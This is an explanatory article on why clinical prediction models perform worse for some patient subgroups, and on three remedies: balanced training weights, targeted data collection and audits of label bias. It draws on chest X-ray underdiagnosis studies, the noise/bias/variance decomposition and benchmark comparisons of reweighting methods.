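# Improving clinical models for underperforming patient groups: balanced training, targeted data collection and label-bias audits

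## Why clinical models are less accurate for some groups of patients

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's scan or medical record to estimate the chance that the patient has a condition or will have some outcome, such as death in hospital. Developers fit the model to past patients whose outcomes are known, and they usually report a single accuracy figure for all patients. When researchers calculate accuracy separately by sex, age group, recorded race or insurance, it is often lower for some groups than for others. They have found such gaps in models that analyze chest X-rays, skin photographs, retinal images and pathology slides.

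Developers have three practical remedies when a model is less accurate for some subgroups. They can give each subgroup equal weight in training, collect more data from the subgroup that the model serves worst, or check whether that subgroup's labels (the recorded answers the model learns from) are systematically wrong. Each remedy addresses a different cause, and a gap in accuracy can have several causes.

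### The chest X-ray study of 2021

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained a standard image-recognition network on three public collections of American chest X-rays, separately and combined: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital (371,858 images), CheXpert from Stanford (223,648) and ChestX-ray14 from the research hospital of the National Institutes of Health (112,120). The network received only the images, not the patient's race, sex, age or insurance. The labels came from software that searched the radiologists' reports for a list of diseases. If the software found none of them in a report, the image was labelled "no finding".

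The study focused on ill patients whom the network classified as healthy. If a hospital used such a network to decide which patients a doctor sees first, these patients would go to the back of the queue. For each subgroup, the researchers calculated the underdiagnosis rate, which is the share of patients with at least one recorded disease whom the network labelled "no finding". They used the same cut-off for all patients and averaged the results of five networks trained from different random starting points.

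In the Boston collection, the only one of the three with race and insurance data, the rate was higher for female patients, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Patients who belonged to two of these groups often had an even higher rate. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women, and the highest rates were among under-20s who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. Female and younger patients also had the highest rates in the Stanford images. In the National Institutes of Health images, the highest rates were instead among men and patients over 80, but that hospital admits only patients whose illness it is studying, and the estimate for the over-80s came from only 37 test images.

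Later models also have this problem. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays paired with their reports, without disease labels. On the Boston images, its underdiagnosis rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points. On a smaller set of 666 Stanford images, it matched or beat radiologists in overall accuracy on three conditions, but its gaps between subgroups were much larger than theirs.

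### How to measure accuracy in a subgroup

Whether a model performs worse for one group of patients, and for which group, depends on the measure used. The terms below are common in the literature. The examples assume 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia.

| Term | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The recorded answer that the model learns to predict | 1 if the report mentions pneumonia, 0 if it does not |
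| Operating threshold | The predicted risk above which the model flags a patient | At a threshold of 0.30, a patient at 0.35 gets a flag and a patient at 0.25 does not |
| True positive rate (sensitivity) | The share of patients with the condition whom the model flags | 80 of the 100: 0.80 |
| False positive rate | The share of patients without the condition whom the model flags | 90 of the 900: 0.10 |
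| AUROC | The probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it | 0.83 means the right order in 83 of 100 such pairs; 0.50 is a coin toss |
| Calibration | Agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency | Of 200 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 20 have the condition |

In the 2021 study, a positive result meant the absence of disease, so the underdiagnosis rate is the false positive rate, or the share of ill patients the model wrongly flags as healthy.

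AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while the true and false positive rates also depend on where the threshold falls. Suppose that three ill patients in group A have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and three healthy ones have 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. The ill patient has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, so the AUROC is 0.89. In group B every score is 0.2 lower, which leaves the order and the AUROC unchanged. At a shared threshold of 0.45, the model flags all three ill patients and one healthy patient in group A. In group B it flags only two of the three ill patients and no healthy ones.

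Something like this seems to explain much of the racial gap in chest X-ray models. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the subgroups with more underdiagnosis also had fewer healthy patients misclassified as ill. They interpreted this as selective underdiagnosis, since a noisy model would have made more errors of both kinds. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) explained the pattern differently in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*. Healthy X-rays are more common in some subgroups. In the Stanford data, "no finding" applied to 9% of Black women over 40 and 21% of those under 40. They argued that when subgroups differ this much in age and disease, a single threshold is bound to produce different error rates.

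Later measurements suggest that the choice of threshold plays a large part in the differences in error rates between racial groups. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, found that their model wrongly cleared Black patients more often than white patients at a fixed threshold, although its AUROC and calibration error did not differ significantly between the two groups. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, found the same contrast between error rates and AUROC with a similar network.

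The broadest test, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), compared 117 chest X-ray models covering 13 findings. Within each of the two hospitals with race data, no model showed a significant racial difference in AUROC. But false positive rates differed significantly in 107 models in Boston, by a median of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, and in 54 models at Stanford, by a median of 6. Among Boston patients under 40, the models detected a median of 70 of 100 findings in white patients and 50 of 100 in Hispanic patients.

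In Boston, a racial gap in AUROC had to exceed roughly 0.08 to be statistically significant, and the median observed gap was 0.06, so moderate racial differences in how well the models rank patients may have gone undetected. The results for age differed from those for race. Within hospitals, AUROC differed significantly between age bands in 64 of the 117 models. The models are therefore worse at telling ill patients from healthy ones in some age groups, and changing the threshold will not fix that.

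The expected calibration error, the most common summary of calibration, rises as the number of test patients falls, even if the model's calibration is unchanged. A model can therefore look badly calibrated for a subgroup just because the subgroup is small.

### Why ordinary training favours large groups

Developers train nearly all these models by empirical risk minimisation (ERM). They choose a loss function, which measures how wrong a prediction is, and then select the model with the lowest average loss over all training examples. Under squared loss, for example, a predicted risk of 0.7 for a patient who has the condition gives a loss of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09.

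ERM makes no mention of subgroups, but the average contains them. If $n_g$ of the $n$ training patients belong to subgroup $g$, and $L_g(h)$ is the average loss of model $h$ in that subgroup, then

$$L(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h(x_i), y_i\big) = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g(h).$$

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) minimizes the average loss over the training data, so each subgroup counts in proportion to its size. With 900 patients from group A and 100 from group B, a change that lowers the loss in A by 0.01 lowers the overall average unless it raises the loss in B by 0.09 or more. In the Boston X-rays with recorded race, 67.6% of images came from white patients and 6.4% from Hispanic patients, so a given reduction in loss for white patients lowered the average more than ten times as much as the same reduction for Hispanic patients.

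These weights do harm only where better predictions for one group mean worse predictions for another. A flexible enough model with unlimited data could make the best possible prediction for every patient, whatever each group's share of the data. Real models have limited flexibility and data, so they have to compromise between groups. Small groups also get some benefit from training on pooled data. In preliminary experiments for *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) fitted a separate model to each group, and errors rose in both groups because neither model could learn from the other group's data.

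Group size is only one of several factors that affect accuracy, and the smallest group does not always have the worst predictions. Women supplied 48% of the Boston X-rays but had a higher underdiagnosis rate than men. Chen and colleagues predicted hospital deaths from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients, 70.8% of them white. Hispanic patients made up 3.4% of the sample and had the lowest error of the five ethnic groups, while a mixed category of "other" patients made up 14.8% and had the highest. Death rates do not explain the pattern either, since Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates (10.9% and 10.3%) but had very different error rates.

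### Noise, bias and variance

To separate the ingredients, Chen and colleagues adapted a standard result of statistics. Imagine that a developer could repeat the whole project many times, each time drawing a fresh training set of the same size, and consider patients with one particular set of recorded features $x$. Three predictions matter for them. The optimal prediction $y^*$ is the true frequency of the outcome among such patients, and no model that sees only $x$ can do better. The main prediction $\tilde{y}$ is the average of what the repeated models predict. The actual prediction $\hat{y}_D$ comes from the one training set $D$ that the developer happens to have. Under squared loss the expected error splits exactly:

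$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat{y}_D)^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-y^*)^2\big]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(y^*-\tilde{y})^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{y}-\hat{y}_D)^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

The cross terms are zero because outcomes average to $y^*$, predictions average to $\tilde{y}$, and a new patient's outcome is independent of the training set.

Suppose that 30% of patients with certain features die. The optimal prediction is 0.30, and the noise is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, the error that remains even for a perfect forecaster. If the repeated models predict 0.40 on average, the bias is 0.10² = 0.01. If individual models scatter around 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.20, the variance is 0.04. The expected error is 0.26. ("Bias" here has its statistical sense, a consistent miss, and implies nothing about prejudice.)

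Averaging over the patients of a group gives the group's noise, bias and variance, and the gap between two groups is the sum of the three differences. Some invented figures show the use of this:

| | Noise | Bias | Variance | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Group B | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Difference | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Variance accounts for 0.06 of the 0.08 gap. Predictions for group B are unstable, as one would expect if the model had seen few such patients. Switching to a more flexible type of model would target the bias, which is the same in both groups, and could easily increase the variance.

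Chen and colleagues proved a version for yes-or-no predictions, and for true and false positive rates, with the same three terms but some signs changed. For example, variance reduces the error where most of the repeated models would give a wrong answer, because a model that disagrees with the majority is right.

A developer can estimate variance on real data by retraining the model on random resamples. Noise and bias are difficult to estimate when patients have many recorded features, and noise estimates aren't guaranteed to be accurate without assumptions about the data. Chen and colleagues tried three methods of estimating noise on a census dataset, predicting who earned more than $50,000. All three methods produced higher noise estimates for men, but one estimate for men was between 0.10 and 0.19 and another was at most 0.04. Such estimates may therefore reliably show which group has more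 noise even when they don't reliably show how much more.

### When one group is harder to predict

Suppose the developer in the example removed all bias and all variance. Group A would still have an error of 0.08 and group B an error of 0.10. Chen and colleagues' Proposition 1 generalises this: if noise differs between two groups, no model can have the same expected error in both, unless it draws on additional information or has more bias or variance than the optimal model. The proof is short. If the gap is zero, then, with $N$, $B$ and $V$ for each group's noise, bias and variance,

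$$N_B - N_A = (B_A - B_B) + (V_A - V_B).$$

The optimal model has no bias and no variance, so for that model the right-hand side is zero. The left-hand side is not.

The developer could still make the errors equal here, but only by adding 0.02 to group A's error, perhaps by randomly altering its predictions. This would not help any patient in group B. Chen and colleagues consider such randomisation unjustifiable in clinical tasks like scoring how ill a patient is.

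Collecting more information about each patient is the better way to reduce noise. Noise is usually called "irreducible error", as in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), but it is irreducible only for a given set of recorded features. Two patients with identical records may differ on a blood test that nobody ordered, and adding the result to the record makes part of what looked like chance predictable.

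Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, make the same distinction, between a model that performs below what is achievable for a group (bias and variance) and a group for which the best achievable performance is lower (noise). It can be hard to tell which applies. Ferrante and Echeveste (2024), in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, give the example of chest X-rays of women, in which breast tissue casts a shadow that can hide disease at the base of the lungs. Even a model trained only on women did worse on women than on men for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and for thickening of the lung's lining, which suggests that women's images are harder to read. But they also cite later experiments on the Stanford and National Institutes of Health images, which suggest that the gap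 comes from peculiarities of the datasets, such as label errors and differences in recording quality, rather than from anatomy.

### Errors in the labels

All of this assumes that the recorded label, $Y$ in the formula, is correct. Chen and colleagues state that historical bias in labels is outside the scope of their work.

This omission matters a good deal in medicine. In the earlier example, patients had a true risk of 30%. If doctors miss a third of the cases in group B, the records show a risk of 20%. The optimal prediction of the label is then 0.20, and a model that predicts it has no bias or variance by the definitions above, even though it understates each of these patients' risk by ten percentage points. The noise is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 instead of 0.21, so the group with less accurate diagnoses appears easier to predict. More data with the same missed diagnoses would only bring the predictions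 closer to 0.20.

Testing usually does not reveal the problem, because the test patients come from the same records as the training patients. Bernhardt and colleagues raised this criticism of the 2021 study, which had split its data at random into training and test sets. If doctors had underdiagnosed some subgroups, a model that copied the doctors could show no gap between groups, while a model that correctly recognised the missed cases would have those answers counted as errors. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had themselves warned that their labels were "not an unbiased ground truth". According to the magazine The Pathologist, they replied by accepting several criticisms, including those about biased training data and the labelling software, and maintained that the datasets contain biases which developers must address before clinical use.

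### Matching causes to remedies

*Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review from October 2026, collected instances of bias in diagnostic AI from the literature. Of these, 38% concerned who was in the data, 21% the design of the algorithm and 19% the labels. These percentages reflect how often each cause was mentioned, so they don't measure how much of any actual gap in accuracy it produces. Label errors are also the cause that an ordinary test is least likely to reveal.

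A difference in bias means that the type of model is too rigid to fit both groups, and Chen and colleagues propose a more flexible one. Balanced ERM also addresses this difference. When a rigid model has to compromise between groups, the weights in the average loss determine which group it fits worse, and balanced ERM shifts the compromise towards the smaller group by weighting every group equally. But it adds no patients, and a difference in variance requires more training examples from the group whose predictions are unstable. The number needed depends on how quickly that group's error falls as its sample grows.

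When accuracy differs between groups because of noise, the remedy is to collect new variables rather than add new patients. To find where new variables might help, Chen and colleagues searched the intensive-care notes for clusters of patients in which error rates differed unusually widely between groups. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 0.12 to 0.30 across ethnic groups, which makes cancer a good candidate for more detailed records. Where two groups have similar AUROCs and differ only in their error rates, Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold before retraining the model, although they did not test whether adjusting the threshold works.

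The proposed remedy for label bias is an audit, in which experts compare a sample of each subgroup's labels with a more reliable standard. If the audit shows that the labels are inaccurate, neither reweighting nor collecting more records of the same kind will correct them. Bernhardt and colleagues consider relabeling the data the most effective response, and possibly the only one.

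## The case for giving each group equal weight in training

Balanced ERM gives every subgroup equal weight in the average loss. Adding it to almost any model takes a few lines of code, and more elaborate methods have not reliably outperformed it on medical data.

### How the weights work

Suppose that a training set has $n$ patients in $G$ subgroups, with $n_g$ of them in subgroup $g$. Balanced ERM gives each patient in subgroup $g$ the weight

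$$w_g = \frac{n}{G \, n_g}.$$

The weights within each subgroup add up to $n/G$, so the weighted average loss is the plain average of the subgroups' own losses:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{g_i}\,\ell\big(h(x_i), y_i\big) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g} L_g(h).$$

With 9,000 patients in group A and 1,000 in group B, each patient in group A has a weight of 10,000 / (2 × 9,000) ≈ 0.56, and each patient in group B has a weight of 10,000 / (2 × 1,000) = 5. A change that lowers group A's average loss by 0.01 now reduces the overall loss only if it raises group B's by less than 0.01, compared with 0.09 under ordinary training.

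Suppose that 10% of group A and 30% of group B have a condition, and that a deliberately crude model must predict the same risk for everybody. Under squared loss, ERM predicts the overall frequency, 12%, so its squared bias is 0.0004 in group A and 0.0324 in group B. Balanced ERM predicts 20%, which makes the squared bias 0.01 in both groups. This helps group B more than it hurts group A, but the average squared bias over all 10,000 patients gets worse. A model that could distinguish the two groups would predict 10% and 30% under either weighting.

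Unequal weights also cost precision. Statisticians express the cost as an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{10{,}000^2}{9{,}000 \times 0.56^2 + 1{,}000 \times 5^2} \approx 3{,}600.$$

A weighted average over these 10,000 patients is about as precise as an unweighted average over 3,600 if losses have the same variance in both groups.

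### Reweighting, oversampling and undersampling

Developers can give the groups equal weight in three ways. Reweighting multiplies each patient's loss by the weight above. Oversampling shows the model each patient in group B nine times as often as each patient in group A, which gives the same average loss as reweighting. Undersampling discards 8,000 patients from group A at random and trains on the remaining 2,000 patients across both groups.

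Repeated examples contain no new information, and a flexible neural network can memorise them. Once it fits every training example almost perfectly, each loss is close to zero, so multiplying it by five changes very little. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, saw this in simulated data with 1,200 irrelevant features. Their reweighted model did well on the worst group early in training but then deteriorated, so they had to stop training at the right moment. Undersampling was less sensitive to the length of training, and they recommend trying it first.

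That advice came from experiments on everyday photographs and text. One of their datasets had 4,795 pictures of birds in four groups, the smallest with 56. Undersampling cut each group to 56, leaving 224 pictures, but it gave the best worst-group accuracy (89.1%) of the seven methods they compared. However, the network had already learned to recognise objects from a large photo collection. Discarding most of the data may do more harm to a clinical model that has to detect faint signs of disease.

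### Balancing groups, or groups and labels together

Idrissi and colleagues define a group as a combination of an attribute and a label, such as blond men. Much of the literature on "balancing" or "reweighting" refers to this second kind of scheme, which has a different effect from balanced ERM. The table applies the main versions to the 10,000 patients above.

| | A, ill | A, healthy | B, ill | B, healthy | Frequency of the condition after weighting (A, B) |
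|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 900 | 8,100 | 300 | 700 | 10%, 30% |
| Weight: equal groups (balanced ERM) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 5 | 5 | 10%, 30% |
| Weight: label independent of group | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 1.26 | 12%, 12% |
| Weight: all four combinations equal | 2.78 | 0.31 | 8.33 | 3.57 | 50%, 50% |

Balanced ERM does not change how common the condition is within each group. Weighting each patient by $P(y)P(g)/P(y,g)$ instead makes the label independent of the group, but group B still has a tenth of the total weight. These weights reduce the influence of ill patients in group B, because the condition is more common there than in the whole population.

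Joint balancing is meant to stop a model from using the group as a shortcut to the label. In the celebrity photographs that Idrissi and colleagues used, 24% of the women and 2% of the men were blond. A network that guesses hair colour partly from sex does well on average but badly on blond men. Giving men and women equal weight would not remove the shortcut, because blond hair would still be twelve times as common among the women.

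### Rival methods and why they might have won

Balanced ERM sets its weights based only on group size. Balancing the Boston X-rays by sex, for example, gives women a weight of only 1.05, despite their higher underdiagnosis rate.

Group DRO sets the weights from the losses themselves. It looks for the model whose highest group loss is as low as possible:

$$\min_h \; \max_{q} \; \sum_g q_g\, L_g(h), \qquad q_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_g q_g = 1.$$

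After each small batch of patients, the algorithm multiplies each group's weight $q_g$ by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $\eta$ is a step size and $L_g$ is the group's loss, and rescales the weights so that they add up to one. If two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.2 and 0.5, and $\eta$ is 0.1, one update moves the weights to 0.49 and 0.51. After 100 updates, the second group has 95% of the weight. In practice, the second group's loss should fall as its weight rises, and the weights should settle once the two losses are equal.

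Training can't equalize the groups' losses if one group is inherently harder to predict. In the crude example, group B's squared loss is at least 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, while group A's is only 0.13 even when the model predicts 30% for everyone. Group DRO therefore predicts 30%, which is the best prediction for group B but takes no account of group A. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested a correction that subtracts from each group's loss an estimate of the part due to how common the outcome is. The equivalent correction here would subtract 0.09 from group A's loss and 0.21 from group B's, and Group DRO would then predict 20%, the same as balanced ERM.

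Just Train Twice does not require a record of which group each patient belongs to. A developer trains a first model briefly, then trains a second model on data that repeats the examples the first one got wrong several times. If the first model has learned a shortcut that fails for some patients, its mistakes should identify those patients, including any in groups that nobody recorded. In clinical data, however, the mistakes also include patients with wrong labels and patients whose outcomes were due to chance, and the second model trains on extra copies of these as well. A related method, adversarially reweighted learning, trains a second network to weight the examples so that the first network's loss is as high as possible.

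Other methods add a penalty to the loss when the model's scores differ between groups among patients with the same label:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{balanced loss} + \lambda \times \text{difference between groups}.$$

One version of the penalty compares only the groups' average scores, and another compares the whole distributions. An adversarial version trains a second network to predict a patient's group from the model's score and the true label, and penalises the model when those predictions are accurate. These penalties could help every group if the model had been relying on signs of group membership that are unrelated to the disease.

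### The chest X-ray benchmark

Zhang and colleagues tested these ideas on the Boston and Stanford X-rays, comparing plain ERM with nine alternatives: balanced ERM, a separate model for each group, Group DRO, Just Train Twice, adversarially reweighted learning, and four methods designed to equalize error rates. The models predicted "no finding", a collapsed lung or a fracture. They defined the groups by one attribute at a time, either race, sex or age (in four bands).

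The comparison was fair to the methods competing with balanced ERM. All methods used the same network. For each method, the researchers tried its main settings, trained five models per setting on different parts of the data, and kept the setting with the highest worst-group AUROC on held-out patients. They then used a separate test set to measure how each method differed from balanced ERM in AUROC, average loss, calibration error, and true and false positive rates, with confidence intervals for each difference.

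No method significantly outperformed balanced ERM on any of these measures. Group DRO did not significantly improve results for the worst group. Just Train Twice and adversarially reweighted learning tended to produce less accurate and less well calibrated models. Balanced ERM beat plain ERM and separate models only in some instances, mainly on AUROC.

The composition of the data may explain why equal weighting had only a small advantage over plain ERM. In the Boston data, 61% of patients were white, 16% Black and 24% of other races, so the weights for race were only 0.55, 2.1 and 1.4. The weights for sex were close to one. AUROC differed most between age groups and was lowest for older patients. The researchers' own check suggested that the labels were least reliable for patients over 80, and weighting cannot correct unreliable labels.

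The penalties gave the clearest result. Zhang and colleagues added them to balanced ERM and raised their strength, $\lambda$, in steps from zero, where the method is balanced ERM itself. A large enough penalty made the true and false positive rates equal across groups, but no group improved on any overall measure as $\lambda$ rose. Whenever a group's sensitivity rose, its specificity fell, and at the settings that achieved equality, AUROC was sharply lower and calibration much worse for every group. Choosing settings by worst-group AUROC therefore favoured weak penalties, which left the gaps in error rates largely open.

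### Results on other data

The same ranking had appeared outside medicine. Idrissi and colleagues compared seven methods on two image datasets and two text datasets, trying 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset. The figures are worst-group accuracies in percent, averaged over the four datasets.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain ERM | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1 |
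| Reweighting by label and attribute | 78.4 |
| Undersampling by label and attribute | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 |

Group DRO leads because of one dataset of sentence pairs, where it scored 78.0 and the next best method, reweighting, scored 69.6. The researchers could only conjecture why it did so much better there. On the other three datasets, undersampling averaged 82.2 and Group DRO 81.3. Undersampling was also about seven times faster.

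The largest effect in their experiments came from how they chose the final model. When they picked settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, the methods lost 10 to 24 points, far more than the differences between methods. A developer who balances the training data but then picks the model with the best overall score may lose the benefit of balancing.

Results on health records were less encouraging. Pfohl and colleagues predicted deaths in hospital, long stays and readmissions among 212,140 patients at Stanford, and deaths in two intensive-care databases. With few exceptions, balanced sampling, separate models and five versions of Group DRO did no better than plain ERM for any group. When the groups were age bands, several versions of Group DRO predicted deaths at Stanford with lower AUROC and worse calibration, particularly for younger patients. Choosing settings by worst-group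 AUROC raised overall AUROC by about 0.007 but did not raise it for the worst group. Pfohl and colleagues concluded that further improvement may require more data or prediction problems with less noise.

The widest comparison is *MEDFAIR* (2022), by Zong, Yang and Hospedales. They trained over 7,000 models to compare eleven algorithms, including oversampling of small groups, on ten sets of medical images, from skin photographs to brain scans. No algorithm was significantly better than plain ERM, either on patients from the same source as the training data or on patients from elsewhere. As Idrissi and colleagues had found, the rule for choosing the final model could matter a good deal for the worst-served group.

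The findings of Zong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues are easier to reconcile than they look. Several of the ten datasets have only a few hundred scans, so a small advantage would be hard to detect, and Zhang and colleagues found an advantage over plain ERM only in some cases. A later result in *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) suggests how small the advantage can be, since balanced sampling by age on the National Institutes of Health images raised the median worst-group AUROC from 0.731 to 0.737.

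The case for balanced ERM therefore rests more on its simplicity than on large gains. It has no extra setting to tune, and on medical data more complicated methods have rarely improved results enough to justify the extra work.

### Newer methods

Research since 2025 has produced many new methods, but few comparisons that could show they outperform balanced ERM. *MultiFair* (Zubair, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combines two kinds of eye scan to detect glaucoma and adjusts the training steps according to how far each group's AUROC lags behind the average. Its AUROC among Black patients was 0.832, compared with 0.824 for the best competing method. The comparison did not include balanced ERM, so simple weights might have produced the same gain. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) compares a new penalty with Group DRO, Just Train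 Twice and a method that adapts the balance of each batch during training, but not with fixed equal weights.

*OxEnsemble* (2025), by Rystrøm, Fu and Russell, comes closest to beating balanced training. They trained 21 small classifiers on top of one shared, fixed network, each on a different part of the data. They adjusted each classifier on its held-out patients until its sensitivity in every group reached a chosen minimum, then combined the 21 classifiers' predictions by vote. They also oversampled minority groups when training the competing methods, so their ERM baseline was close to balanced ERM. They scored each method by the best accuracy it could reach at a given minimum sensitivity, averaged over minimums from 50% to 100%.

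On skin photographs in which the smallest group had 60 positive examples, the new method scored 67.7 and ERM scored 51.3. On a second set of skin images, the scores were 71.1 and 65.7. Much of the improvement came from voting itself. Simpler ensembles, whose members did not have to meet a minimum sensitivity, scored 57.0 on the first set, and the two versions scored 69.2 and 69.8 on the second. This fits the decomposition of error into noise, bias and variance, because averaging many models reduces variance and equal weighting does not.

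The comparison was not quite even, because ERM had one threshold for all patients while the new method could adjust its decisions by group, and the researchers did no additional search for ERM's best settings. The score also measures decisions at a threshold, so it does not show whether the ensemble ranks patients in the worst-served group better. The comparison is still good evidence that an ensemble with a guaranteed minimum sensitivity can do more for very small groups than oversampling alone, and a developer can use both.

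Lower thresholds account for much of the gain in another recent study. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect rare findings on chest X-rays, giving extra weight to rare combinations of finding and subgroup, and then lowered its thresholds. On a Vietnamese dataset, the model missed 67% of rare findings with standard training, 47% with the weights and 27% after the thresholds were also lowered, but the test set had only 56 such findings. On the much larger Boston set, it missed 86% with standard training, 87% with the weights and 74% after the thresholds were lowered.

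The researchers also applied the new thresholds to models trained without subgroup weights. In Boston, a model with the same basic loss but no such weights missed 73% of findings, slightly fewer than with the weights, so the weights did not help there. A drawback of the thresholds is that they raised the number of rare-finding alerts in the Vietnamese data from 5 to 39 per 100 X-rays. Pham and colleagues did not include ordinary balanced ERM, but Group DRO missed more rare findings than their method on both datasets.

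### Effects on calibration

Critics of reweighting warn that it disturbs calibration. How far this applies depends on which weights a developer uses.

Equal group weighting gives ill and healthy patients in the same group the same weight, so it doesn't change how often the condition occurs among patients in that group with given features. A flexible model that can recognise the group should therefore still learn the correct risk. A rigid model may not, as with the crude model above, which predicted 20% for a population in which 12% were ill. Balancing can also improve calibration on real data. Pfohl and colleagues found that balanced sampling reduced the calibration error for Black patients by 0.0035, from 0.0065, in predicting deaths at Stanford.

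Joint weights distort risks by design. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, work out the size of the change for a logistic regression that includes group membership. The log-odds of a risk $p$ are $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the weights that make label and group independent shift every prediction in group $g$ by

$$\operatorname{logit} P(Y=1) - \operatorname{logit} P(Y=1 \mid g).$$

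In the 10,000 patients above, the overall frequency is 12% and group B's is 30%, so the shift for group B is −1.99 + 0.85 = −1.14. A patient in group B with a true risk of 50% receives a prediction of 24%. In group A, the shift is +0.21, and a patient with the same true risk receives a prediction of 55%. The shift is larger for group B because group A has more patients, which brings the overall frequency closer to group A's.

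Ionescu and colleagues simulated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people each to see whom reweighting harms. In one scenario, a minority making up 20% of the population had the condition more often than the majority (13.5% against 10%). Joint weights narrowed the gap between the groups in the share of cases missed, but three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority. The share of minority cases missed rose from 31% to 37%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority members. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who checked only that figure would not have noticed the increase.

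Gains in equality after reweighting therefore need closer examination. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), a study of treatment for opioid addiction, found that reweighting brought the false positive rates of racial groups much closer together. With logistic regression, the lowest rate was 54% of the highest before reweighting and 97% after. A developer cannot tell from this ratio whether the worst-off group improved or the others got worse. The simulations also assume correct labels. If a group's cases often go unrecorded, an upward shift in its predictions may correct an underestimate.

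### Dependencies that balancing leaves or creates

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, examined when joint balancing removes a shortcut. They first trained a network to classify handwritten digits as below five or not. Each image had a strip of red or blue noise at the top, and in the training data its colour nearly always matched the correct answer. On test images where colour and digit were unrelated, the network's accuracy was 72% overall and only 38% for the worst combination of colour and digit class. Joint balancing raised these figures to 88% and 84%.

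The digit determines what the picture looks like, much as a disease determines what an X-ray looks like. In many risk models, by contrast, the recorded features, such as blood pressure, help to cause the outcome. Joint balancing can then make the outcome depend on group among people with the same features, even if it did not before. Suppose that, in two equally large groups, 50% of people with high blood pressure have a stroke and 10% of the others do. High blood pressure affects 25% of group A and 75% of group B, so 20% of group A and 40% of group B have a stroke. Joint weights bring both rates to 30%, but in the weighted data, 63% of people with high blood pressure in group A have a stroke, compared with 39% in group B. A model trained on these data will give different predictions to two people with the same true risk because they belong to different groups. Equal group weights would have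 left the stroke rate among people with high blood pressure at 50% in both groups.

Schrouff and colleagues ran a test of this type on product reviews with an artificial marker in the text. Joint balancing raised accuracy for the worst-performing combination from 9% to 40%, but lowered accuracy on data like the training data from 66% to 57%.

Balancing can also miss part of the problem. When the researchers added a second clue to the digit pictures, a green cross whose position was correlated with the label, and balanced only for colour, the network's accuracy was 65% overall and 56% for the worst combination. A hospital could have the same problem if it balanced its X-rays by sex while the type of scanner was still correlated with both sex and disease. When the colour of the noise depended on the digit and the hidden factor together, joint balancing left the worst combination with an accuracy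 of zero. According to their analysis, a penalty can succeed in that case, so the poor results of penalties on chest X-rays do not rule them out for every task. They also proved that joint balancing can undermine a penalty applied on top of it, so combining the two can make matters worse.

### Which groups to balance

A developer first has to decide what counts as a group, and most of the experiments above balanced one attribute at a time. Weighting racial groups equally does not specifically help older patients, and it can even reduce the weight of the group with the least accurate predictions. In the Stanford hospital data that Pfohl and colleagues used, white patients had the lowest AUROC for death in hospital (0.80, against 0.82 for Black patients and 0.84 for the rest). They were also 53% of the sample, so giving five racial groups equal weight would cut each white patient's weight from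 1 to 0.38. The differences in AUROC were small, but a developer who wants to raise the lowest score would have little reason to choose these weights.

Researchers often divide skin photographs into lighter types (I to III) and darker types (IV to VI). Rystrøm and colleagues point out that such broad groups can mask harm to people with the darkest skin, type VI, who supply only 0.4% of the positive examples in one widely used collection. Weighting the two groups equally would give people with type VI skin no more weight than anyone else in the darker group. Rystrøm and colleagues therefore treated types V and VI as separate groups.

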